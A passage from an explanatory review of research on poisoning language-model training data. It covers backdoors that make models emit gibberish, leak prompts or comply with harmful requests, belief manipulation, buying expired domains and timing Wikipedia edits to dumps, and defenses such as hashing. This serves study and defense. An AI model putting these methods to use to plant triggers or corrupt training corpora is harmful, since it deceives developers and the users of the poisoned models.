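# Poisoning the Pretraining Data of Language Models: Academic Demonstrations and Larger Studies with AI Developers

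## How web text can carry an attack into a language model

Data poisoning means altering some of a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers described such attacks on much simpler classifiers in 2012. The attacks matter more now because developers train language models on text scraped from the public web, where almost anybody can put text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that a stranger can edit a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit, or fill their own website with a billion words of anything.

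### From web page to assistant

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is the unit of text the model reads, often a word or part of one. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. A "13B" model has 13 billion parameters.

Pretraining text comes mostly from web crawls. A crawler is a program that visits web pages and saves copies, and the non-profit Common Crawl regularly publishes very large collections of these copies. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), Common Crawl supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus, and all of the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. An extraction tool reduces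 each saved page to plain text by removing menus and other boilerplate. Filters then remove unwanted documents. In the Dolma 3 pipeline, simple rules drop pages from blocklisted addresses, pages of unsuitable length, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. A language classifier keeps the English documents, a quality classifier scores every remaining document and discards those with low scores, and a separate step removes duplicates.

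In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across this whole corpus. The resulting base model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a useful assistant through post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training follows, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO), where the model learns to favour the better answer in each pair. Many pipelines end with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers or actions that pass some check.

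In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document an entire pipeline of this kind, down to the individual training documents. They pretrained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Before post-training, they trained the models on another 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion tokens for handling long documents. Commercial developers publish much less, so most of what outsiders know in detail about the path from web page to model comes from open projects. Graf and colleagues caution that the crawlers of the large AI companies may differ from Common Crawl in scope, frequency and filtering.

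### Where an outsider can reach the data

An outsider has to place the text on a web page before the page is copied. The page may be the attacker's own, or it may be someone else's that accepts contributions, such as a wiki, forum or comment section. According to Graf and colleagues, site owners decide whether strangers can add text, the operators of crawlers and extraction tools determine how much of the page survives copying, and model developers choose the filters. An attacker has little or no direct influence over any of this, but can privately test text against a filter that has been publicly released.

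The filters offer less protection than one would expect from how many there are. They are designed to remove junk, and no step in the standard pipeline looks for text written to change a model. The filters also score each document as a whole, so a few planted lines in a long and otherwise good page don't stop the page from scoring well.

Timing also matters, because web datasets are distributed in two forms. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some are only lists of addresses. Each user downloads the content afresh, possibly years after the compilers looked at it, and it may have changed since then. Others are snapshots, for which a curator copies the content at one moment and everyone trains on that copy, including any vandalism on the page at the time.

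Attackers could also target post-training data. Developers often buy it from outside contractors, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mention in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker might infiltrate one, but they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less. Post-training sets are also smaller, and developers curate and check them closely, whereas a pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read. If a developer later discovers poison in a pretraining corpus, it may have to retrain the model from scratch, which is a serious expense even for an open research project. Base training of the 32B Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 GPUs.

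### What the attacker wants the model to do

Many attacks in this literature plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters or a wider context.

The simplest behaviour to plant is gibberish, which a denial-of-service backdoor makes the model produce after the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could place the trigger on its own pages to prevent AI systems that retrieve them from producing a usable summary. Experimenters like this attack because it is easy to measure. Perplexity is a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Ordinary prose scores low and random tokens score high, so a jump in perplexity after the trigger shows that the backdoor works.

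A backdoor can also make a model give a harmful answer or take a harmful action. The model might comply with a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse, or repeat confidential instructions from its operator. The potential harm is greater when the model is an agent, which can use tools and run commands on a computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions on the user's own machine. All these attacks require the trigger to appear in the model's input. The attacker might type it, leave it where an agent will read it, or choose a trigger that the victim's own files are likely to contain already.

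Belief manipulation changes what the model says about a subject or product, and it needs no trigger. The model might recommend one make of printer over another, or get the relative lengths of two rivers wrong. The change reaches every user who asks about the topic, and the attacker need not do anything once the model is in use. Graf and colleagues compare the method to propaganda campaigns on social media, except that it targets crawlers instead of human readers. The motives are familiar, since companies already pay a good deal to influence what people hear about their products.

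### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers test a model by scoring its answers to large sets of questions. These tests reveal only the behaviour that the questions bring out, and no standard benchmark contains a trigger string that an attacker chose in private. Trying random strings is very unlikely to find the trigger, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token sequences and a million billion three-token sequences, and the trigger may be longer.

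The attacker also tries to avoid detection. The threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can do and wants) in Souly and colleagues' study includes the goal of preserving the model's normal behaviour and abilities whenever the trigger is absent. If an attack damaged the model in general, the developer would notice in the first round of evaluation. If the attack succeeds, the model gets the same benchmark scores as a clean one, and a capability test on clean inputs, in the words of Hu and colleagues, "gives no hint that the backdoor is present".

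Belief manipulation escapes testing for a different reason. Anyone who asks the right question will see the effect, but the tester has to think of that question. Testers can check a factual error against the correct answer, but there may be no correct answer about which of two printers is better, and a model that prefers one could have learned that from honest reviews.

Anthropic, a language model developer and one of the three organisations behind the study by Souly and colleagues, is more hopeful about defending against poisoning because the attacker has to commit to the poison first, and the developer can then take its time examining both the data and the trained model. This is an advantage, but the developer still has to work out what to look for in several trillion tokens.

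### Can it get in, does the model learn it, does it last?

An attack on a deployed model succeeds only if the planted text enters the training corpus, the model learns the intended behaviour from it, and that behaviour lasts until deployment. Researchers have mostly studied these conditions separately and with different methods, so readers can easily assume that a result about one condition also settles the others.

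Whether an attacker can get data in is a question about the internet, and answering it takes no model training at all. For a long time hardly anyone asked. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2023 that an enormous literature on poisoning began by presuming an attacker who could already modify the training set. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and offered this neglect of the practical problem as one possible explanation. Graf and colleagues have since broken the problem into a product of probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

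P(included) = P(a stranger can add text to the page) × P(crawling and extraction keep the text) × P(the document passes the filters)

A low value anywhere in the product makes the whole route unattractive, however well the other steps go.

Researchers run training experiments to test whether a model learns from poisoned documents. They add the documents to a corpus themselves, pretrain a model on it and measure its output, so the results don't show whether an outsider could have put the documents there.

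To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers have to put the poisoned model through post-training on clean data and then test it again. For some attacks, they need post-training even to see whether the poisoning worked. A base model has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests, so researchers cannot test whether a backdoor stops it from refusing. They can test whether a backdoor makes a base model produce gibberish straight away, which helps to explain why the largest experiments use this attack even though few criminals would have reason to. Even strong evidence about gibberish in base models therefore leaves much uncertain about harmful behaviour in finished assistants.

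### Poison rate and poison count

Studies state the amount of poison in two ways. The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents. A simple formula connects them when the rate is a share of tokens:

poison count = poison rate × corpus tokens ÷ tokens per poisoned document

A low poison rate can still mean a large number of documents. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, a rate of 0.1% amounts to 260 million poisoned tokens. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so that total equals about 155,000 documents of that length.

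The conversion depends heavily on document length. With documents a tenth as long, the same rate would require 1.55 million of them. It also depends on the unit used to measure the rate. Carlini and colleagues report shares of images for image datasets, Zhang and colleagues report shares of tokens, and Graf and colleagues use both documents and tokens, depending on the question. A long page with one planted comment counts as a whole poisoned document but contains very few poisoned tokens. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could simply make the page bigger. That would raise the share of poisoned tokens but leave the number of poisoned documents at one.

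Developers often train a model on their better sources more than once. Ettinger and colleagues repeat high-quality text in their mix, and developers commonly give Wikipedia extra weight. A model may therefore train on one poisoned page in such a source several times.

### Why a fixed rate means more poison for larger models

The amount of text used to train a model depends on the model's size. The usual reference for this relationship is DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which examined how to divide a fixed budget of computation between a larger model and more training text. The computation C needed for a training run is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so for a given C a developer can increase N or D only by reducing the other. The researchers trained more than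 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that N and D should grow in equal proportion, each roughly with the square root of C. They tested this prediction with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the older Gopher, which had used the same amount of computation on 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and "Chinchilla-optimal" now means training at about that ratio, which is a rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which re-examined the original analysis, notes that others have replicated the finding that parameters and training tokens should grow in proportion, but that the best ratio seems to be lower for higher-quality data.

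If D is 20 × N, then at a fixed poisoning rate r and a document length of L tokens, the number of poisoned documents is r × 20N ÷ L, which rises in direct proportion to the size of the model. The table gives this number for several model sizes, with documents of 1,680 tokens. Its last row instead uses the actual pretraining length of the larger Olmo 3 model, which is far above 20 tokens per parameter.

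| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents at 0.1% of tokens | Poisoned documents at 0.001% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | about 70 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | about 240 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | about 830 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | about 1,550 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | about 830,000 | about 8,300 |
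| 32 billion (Olmo 3) | 5.5 trillion | about 3.3 million | about 33,000 |

Long training of this kind has become normal. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that the earlier OLMo-7B was trained on 17.5 times its Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and Meta's Llama 3 70B on more than 10 times. Developers do this to save money, since a small model trained on a great deal of text is cheaper to run than a large one (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). If poisoning requires a fixed share of the tokens, longer training makes the attacker's job harder.

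Researchers disagree about whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. The argument for a fixed share is that clean text dilutes the poison, so a model trained on twenty times as much clean text should need twenty times as much poison. Souly and colleagues argue that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which works against dilution, and they found that the number of poisoned examples needed for simple backdoors stays nearly constant. They also consider a fixed percentage unrealistic for large models because it would require more poison than any attacker would produce. Zhang and colleagues had used a rate of 0.1% and thought an attacker could achieve it. Part of this disagreement is about how much text a stranger can place in a training corpus, rather than how models learn.

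## Measurements of who could insert data: expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues studied whether a stranger could in practice get data into a large training set. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, an academic conference, accepted the paper for 2024. The work was academic in kind, but only some of the researchers worked at a university, ETH Zurich. The others worked at Google DeepMind, Google, NVIDIA and the security company Robust Intelligence.

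The researchers assumed an attacker with little money and no special skill, who knows only what a dataset's publisher has made public. This attacker can't add to the dataset's list of addresses or change its captions, and can only alter the contents of a small number of web pages. The researchers described two attacks that work within these limits. In split-view poisoning, the attacker buys web domains that a dataset still points to. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page, such as a Wikipedia article, shortly before somebody copies it. Wikipedia was the example they studied.

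### Why a list of web addresses is not a fixed dataset

Split-view poisoning mostly concerns image datasets. LAION-5B, from the non-profit LAION, is a list of about five billion image web addresses, each paired with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy law give a publisher further reasons not to distribute copies. LAION therefore publishes only the list, and anyone who wants the images runs a program that downloads them from those addresses.

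Unless the list also records a fingerprint of each image, the user cannot tell whether an address still returns the image the publisher saw.

Domain names make this easy to exploit because a site's operator only rents the name and has to keep renewing it. If the operator stops paying, anybody can rent it and decide what to send back when a program requests one of the old image addresses. Criminals have long used lapsed domains for other purposes, such as impersonating defunct banks or serving malware through abandoned code libraries. Attacking a dataset is easier than most attacks because the attacker doesn't need to know when the victim will download the images. Every download after the purchase is affected for as long as the attacker keeps paying for the name.

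Publishers have continued to release datasets as lists of web addresses. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, a 2025 audit of the CommonPool dataset, the dataset's curators downloaded and deduplicated images in 2023, then released a table of 12.8 billion addresses with captions and image hashes. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the web again.

### Counting the domains for sale

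Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten datasets from two data centres in different places, in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that it did not exist, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They excluded domains held by squatters, who buy names to resell them, because buying from squatters is slow and expensive. They then calculated what share of each dataset's images would come from domains bought with $1,000, starting with the domains that had the most images per dollar.

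| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
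| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

The paper is slightly inconsistent about the last column, since its text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for the same ten datasets. Both sets of shares are small, but the datasets are so large that even a small share contains many images. The study's best-known figure is that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, at July 2023 domain prices. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. The $60 covers one year, after which the attacker would have to renew the domains.

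Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but a new dataset can also be vulnerable. The researchers ran the same check on COYO-700M the day it was released, 30 August 2022. Expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total already accounted for 0.1% of its images. The dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, and some of the first domains visited had expired in that time.

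### Who was still downloading the images

Buying an expired domain lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people are still downloading it. To measure this, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, three with the most images and three chosen at random, and recorded every request that reached them for twelve months from August 2022. They answered each image request with an ordinary "not found" error, so a downloader would see only another dead link.

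About 15 million requests arrived each month, some from web crawlers and other visitors that were not downloading a dataset. The researchers therefore counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset, including some from all six domains, and if at least half of its requests were for images in that dataset. For CC-3M, these conditions reduced the count from 2,401 addresses a month to 64. The datasets list their images in random order, and most of the remaining visitors requested the images in that same order, which is hard to explain unless they were reading from the list.

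Over six months, more than 800 downloads passed the test. The true number is probably higher, because the count excludes downloads spread over several machines. The very large datasets had fewer complete downloads than the smaller ones, apparently because people mostly take subsets from them. Students and hobbyists also download these datasets, and the logs don't record who trained a model or released one.

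### Where the 0.01% yardstick comes from

Carlini and colleagues treat control over 0.01% of a dataset as enough for an attack. They take this figure from Carlini and Terzis (2021), who attacked CLIP-style models in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. These models learn from captioned images by turning each image and each caption into a list of numbers, which training adjusts so that the lists for an image and its own caption are similar. To classify a new picture, a user compares it with a short caption for each possible label and picks the closest match.

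Carlini and Terzis trained these models on CC-3M, which holds about three million captioned images, and planted a backdoor triggered by a small patch on the picture. With 300 poisoned images (0.01% of the dataset), the trained classifier gave the attacker's label to half of the pictures with the patch. They also tried to change the label of only one chosen picture, and this worked in 40% of attempts with three poisoned examples. Comparable earlier attacks on smaller, carefully labelled datasets had needed to poison about 1% of the data.

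Another result from Carlini and Terzis bears more directly on the dispute about poison rate and poison count. They kept the number of poisoned images at 300 and increased the dataset from 50,000 images to three million, which lowered the poison rate from 0.6% to 0.01%. The backdoor stayed about equally strong. With only 75 poisoned images, it held up until the dataset reached a million images and weakened at two and three million. Larger models were also easier to poison. A model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did. These models are tiny by present standards, and Carlini and Terzis measured the effect of size through the similarity of backdoored images, because counting successful attacks would have required far more training runs. Even so, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that poisoning requires a rate of 0.01%, which may only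 be what 300 images amount to in a dataset of three million.

Carlini and Terzis had let the attacker write the captions in their experiments on CC-3M. The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, and LAION-400M is more than a hundred times larger than CC-3M. To test the attack under these conditions, Carlini and colleagues simulated a purchase in their 2023 study. They picked images on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, replaced those images in a private copy of LAION-400M, kept the original captions, and trained one CLIP-type model on the result.

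They had two goals, with ten targets for each. The first was to make the model classify a particular picture as some unrelated object, and the second was to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a harmless picture as unsafe. They replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The first attack worked for 60% of its targets and the second for 90% (the main text says "above 90%"). Because all twenty targets shared one training run, up to 20,000 images were false, about 0.005% of the total. The 60% figure represents only six pictures, and a second run might well have given five or eight. The test still shows that an attacker can succeed without controlling the captions, and with far less than 0.01% of the data.

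However, CLIP doesn't write text, and nobody in this study trained a language model on altered data. The results therefore don't show how much altered text it would take to poison one. For language models, the study provides evidence about who could insert data into the training set.

### The search for a real attack

Lapsed domains had been on sale for years, so someone might already have used them to poison the data. The researchers looked for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images. They examined every domain with more than ten images in CC-3M, for which they had the original images to compare. They found one, owned by a squatter who answered every request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison that flagged any change to a file found two more, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse and later re-encoded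 the images.

LAION-400M was harder to search for attacks because so many of its images had changed for innocent reasons. Between its release and August 2022, about 183 million images had changed by the researchers' measure, and 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This is decent evidence against a large, careless attack but weaker evidence against a small one, particularly because they no longer had the original files for this dataset. They had to rely on a model to measure how similar the images were, so they would have missed an attacker's replacements that were similar enough to the originals.

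*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools that website owners now run to feed bad data to AI crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, appeared in December 2025 and targets language models. Running these tools does not necessarily mean that their output reaches a training corpus.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Frontrunning targets text, so it is more relevant to language models. Wikipedia forbids crawlers to copy its live site, so developers train on "dumps", complete copies of all articles published by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will rarely still be there when the dump program copies the article. But if the program does copy the edit, it stays in that dump permanently, even if an editor repairs the live article a minute later. The attacker therefore needs to know when the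 program will copy the article.

At the time of the study this was easy to estimate. Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several programs ran side by side, and each worked through its own block of articles in numerical order. The whole job took nearly a day, but it ran at almost the same pace every time, and Wikimedia announced the start publicly. An article's place in the previous dump therefore predicted its place in the next one:

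predicted copying time = start of this dump + (copying time in the last dump − start of the last dump)

The dumps don't record when the program copied each article, so the researchers estimated the times from the public edit history. If a dump contains an article's 2 p.m. edit but not its 9 p.m. edit, the program copied the article between those times. Neighbouring articles narrow the interval, because the program copied them in order. The researchers fitted a straight line through these intervals, and on average the line lay 27 minutes from the farther end of the interval. When they used the estimates to predict copying times for the next dump, most of the predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. Combining the two errors, they estimated that an attacker could predict when an article would be copied to within about an hour.

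The researchers then used 18 months of Wikipedia edits, from January 2021 to June 2022, to estimate how long a bad edit survives, because they considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia and time the response. They identified reversions by the wording of editors' comments and assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

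An edit gets into the dump if the attacker makes it before the program copies the article and no editor removes it in the meantime. The researchers combined the two conditions for each article and took the average:

share of edits in the dump = average over articles of [1 if the edit comes before copying, otherwise 0] × [probability that nobody has reverted it by the time of copying]

The attacker has to compromise on timing, because an earlier edit is more likely to meet the first condition but less likely to meet the second. The exact copying times were unknown, so the researchers made their estimate deliberately pessimistic. They counted an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest possible copying time and survived until the latest possible one. With the best choice of timing, the result was 6.5%.

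This number means that if someone made one bad edit to every article in English Wikipedia and nobody stopped them, at least 6.5% of the articles would be altered in the dump. Carlini and colleagues say that limits on the rate of editing and bans on IP addresses would probably keep an attacker well below this figure. At the same rate of success, altering a hundred articles would take about 1,500 edits. The calculation also uses the best timing, chosen with hindsight, which slightly overstates an attacker's success. Other simplifications understate it. The calculation allows only one attempt per article, but an attacker could try again. The survival data also include only edits that somebody noticed and reverted, and a subtle falsehood might last much longer than ordinary vandalism.

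The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias came out as easier to poison than the English one. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the copying times more predictable. The very low estimates are less informative, because the intervals around each copying time are wide in a language with few edits, and the pessimistic sum is then low whatever the real risk. The researchers also had to identify reversions in languages whose Wikipedias none of them edited. Multilingual training sets tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do, which worries the researchers more than any particular rate.

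Wikipedia now makes up a smaller share of the training data for English models. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later collection. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in a modern pretraining corpus. Altering 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would affect about 0.004% of the corpus, before any extra weight a developer gives to Wikipedia. This small share is one reason Graf and colleagues turned to comment sections on ordinary websites. Whether 0.004% is enough to affect a model depends on how language models learn from poisoned data, which Carlini and colleagues did not test.

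### Hashes, delays and what they cost

Cryptographic hashing, a decades-old technique, can completely prevent split-view poisoning. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. If a dataset's publisher stores the hash of every image next to its address, the downloading program can recompute each hash and discard any image that doesn't match.

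Of the ten datasets, only the two small face collections, FaceScrub and PubFig, came with cryptographic hashes of their images, and most of the download scripts in use for them ignored the hashes. The conference's reviewers counted this against the paper because, in their view, an attack that works only where standard protection is missing reveals no new weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked the protection, and that three more had appeared without it after they first made their results public. Their argument is stronger. The reviewers are right that the weakness is old, but that does not help a developer who trains on the altered images.

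Leaving out the hashes also keeps images that have changed for harmless reasons. The researchers had a 2018 copy of CC-3M, with 3.3 million images, and fetched the same addresses again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Site owners had resized, cropped, re-encoded or otherwise changed the other 1.8 million. A strict check would discard 62% of the surviving images to exclude an attack that nobody has yet seen. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a false image to match it.

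For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed two defenses. The first is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker can't predict when a given article will be copied and would have to keep a bad edit in place for most of a day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so the researchers estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles. The second is to hold each copy back for a while and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so waiting a day would cut the vandalism in a dump to a fifth. Neither defense would help much against someone who keeps restoring the edit from new accounts, or who makes changes that look correct to a human reader. Neither would work for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no community of editors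 to correct it.

### What the maintainers did

The researchers contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six of the datasets, the four from LAION and the two Conceptual Captions sets, now come with hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that sent about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Users who would rather have the extra images can leave the check off.

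LAION later used the hashes to remove links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. It had withdrawn LAION-5B in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found such links in the dataset. LAION (2024) says it had computed hashes for the whole dataset in March 2023 because of the poisoning study. By comparing them with lists of hashes from child protection organisations, it removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open an image. LAION names the older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, whereas Carlini and colleagues name SHA-256. In mid-2026, LAION's page for one English-language version of the cleaned list showed 4,269 downloads in a month. The page counts only downloads of the list, not how many people went on to fetch the images or check the hashes.

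Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. It does not appear to have announced a random order or a holding period since, but it has replaced the system that the researchers measured. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, engineers planned to build the dumps from a continuous stream of page changes, with a delay of at most two days. They wrote in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* that they were making the move to guarantee a level of service and switch off the old system. A user's report on Wikimedia Phabricator shows that the new system was producing files for English Wikipedia by January 2026, and the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now marks the old dumps as deprecated.

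The change could raise or lower the risk of poisoning. A delay gives editors time to repair an article, but this helps only if the export includes the repairs. If the new system instead freezes every article at one announced moment, an attacker would no longer have to predict when each article will be copied. The 6.5% estimate applies to the old system, so someone would have to measure the new one to find out how the risk has changed.

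## Academic training experiments that fixed the share of poisoned data

Carlini and colleagues measured who could get altered text into a training set, but finding out how that text affects a language model requires training one on it. Pretraining is expensive, so until 2024 researchers mostly poisoned the much smaller datasets that developers use to adapt a pretrained model. The attacker in these experiments has access that someone who only controls a website usually lacks.

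### Early attacks on fine-tuning data

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues attacked models that are small by current standards in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2021). They assumed an attacker who can add a few examples to the training set and wants the model to make errors whenever an input contains a particular phrase. To craft the examples, they calculated how changing an example would affect the trained model. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that this calculation required too much compute for models with more than 10 billion parameters, and looked for a less demanding method in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*.

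Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning in which the model learns from many tasks phrased as instructions. Wan and colleagues assume that the attacker can contribute a few dozen to a few hundred examples to a much larger pool, but can't see the model's parameters. The assumption was plausible at the time because some public instruction datasets invited anyone to submit tasks, and OpenAI collected prompts from its customers for training.

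"Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning" reports experiments on versions of T5, an older open model, that ranged from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them on ten datasets for judging sentiment or toxicity, with about 500 examples from each. They added a total of 20 to 400 poisoned examples to five of these datasets, meant to make the model judge any text containing a certain name as positive. They then tested the model on thirteen tasks not seen in training. The models with 3 and 11 billion parameters misjudged nearly all the negative texts that contained the name, while their accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

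About 100 poisoned examples were enough for the larger models, but these made up roughly 2% of the training examples, and the models trained on the full set ten times.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr attacked a later stage of training. They poisoned the human preference data that developers use in reinforcement learning, aiming to plant a trigger that makes the assistant comply with any harmful request. This attacker must be able to supply or edit the human judgements, and Hu and colleagues point out that an ordinary participant on the web can't reach the stages after pretraining. The studies show how easily a model learns from poisoned examples in its training data, but they leave open whether a much smaller share, spread through a web-scale corpus, would have any effect.

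### The first poisoned pretraining runs

Zhang and colleagues were the first to pretrain language models on poisoned text and then turn them into assistants. The researchers came from Carnegie Mellon University, ETH Zurich, Meta and Google DeepMind. Using the training code of OLMo, an open predecessor of Olmo 3, they pretrained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens sampled from Dolma, the corpus behind the original OLMo models. In most runs, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million.

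The attacker in this study can write documents with any content but cannot control when the model sees them, so the researchers scattered them through the corpus at random. The attacker also knows nothing about the model's design or its post-training. Since the aim was to affect a finished assistant, the poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five existing models. Post-training used a different format, so the planted behaviour had to carry over to a new format as well as survive further training.

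The researchers post-trained the models following a recipe that Meta had published for Llama 3. They first applied SFT, using one public dataset for helpfulness and another for safety, and used an automatic classifier to remove unsafe answers from the safety dataset. They then applied DPO on the same data. They called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after both stages, compared with a model trained without poison. This is a lenient standard, and the size of the remaining effect varied widely among the attacks that met it.

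The computation required limited how much the researchers could try. The poisoned models alone took 35 pretraining runs, for four goals at the 0.1% rate and three lower rates for one of the goals, each at five model sizes. The researchers estimate that all their experiments used about 1.75 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. That is less than a third of the computation DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, as estimated by the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens.

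### Four goals and four kinds of measurement

The table gives the results at a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens, after both SFT and DPO.

| Attacker's goal | What the researchers measured | Result | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (denial of service) | Share of answers with a perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% of answers | No clear pattern |
| Repeating a private prompt after a trigger | Share of the prompt that the model repeats, best of ten answers | More leakage than a handcrafted attack, except in the smallest model | Larger models leaked more |
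| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger (jailbreak) | Share of answers that a safety classifier marks as unsafe | No measurable increase | No clear pattern |
| Favouring a product or false claim (belief manipulation) | How often the attacker's answer is the more probable one | Consistent shift towards the attacker's answer | No clear pattern |

To test the denial-of-service backdoor, Zhang and colleagues gave the finished assistants ordinary instructions followed by the trigger. They measured the perplexity of each answer with Llama 3 8B and counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which means that Llama gives the average token a probability of less than 1%. The poisoned assistants produced gibberish for up to 100% of the prompts. Without the trigger, they produced gibberish no more often than clean models.

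The second backdoor makes an assistant repeat the text it has been given, which could include an operator's confidential instructions. The researchers scored each answer by finding the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in the prompt and the answer, then dividing its length by the length of the prompt. They kept the best score from ten answers because an attacker can usually try several times. They compared the backdoor with handcrafted prompts meant to get clean models to reveal the text. The backdoor did worse than the handcrafted prompts on the 604-million-parameter model and better on the larger ones.

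Prompt leaking is the only attack goal for which model size clearly mattered, and the reason is unclear. In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, Zhang and colleagues suggested that larger models may learn malicious patterns more readily during pretraining. In the final version, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they point instead to larger models' better ability to follow instructions. The second explanation seems safer, because a model that is bad at copying a long prompt will leak little of it however well it has learned the trigger.

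Belief manipulation has no trigger, so it had to be tested differently. The researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, and in the factual ones they always promoted the wrong answer. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with two opposite answers. The researchers used 40 of the questions in the poison and held back 10 for testing. The attack succeeded on a test question if the model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to the opposite one.

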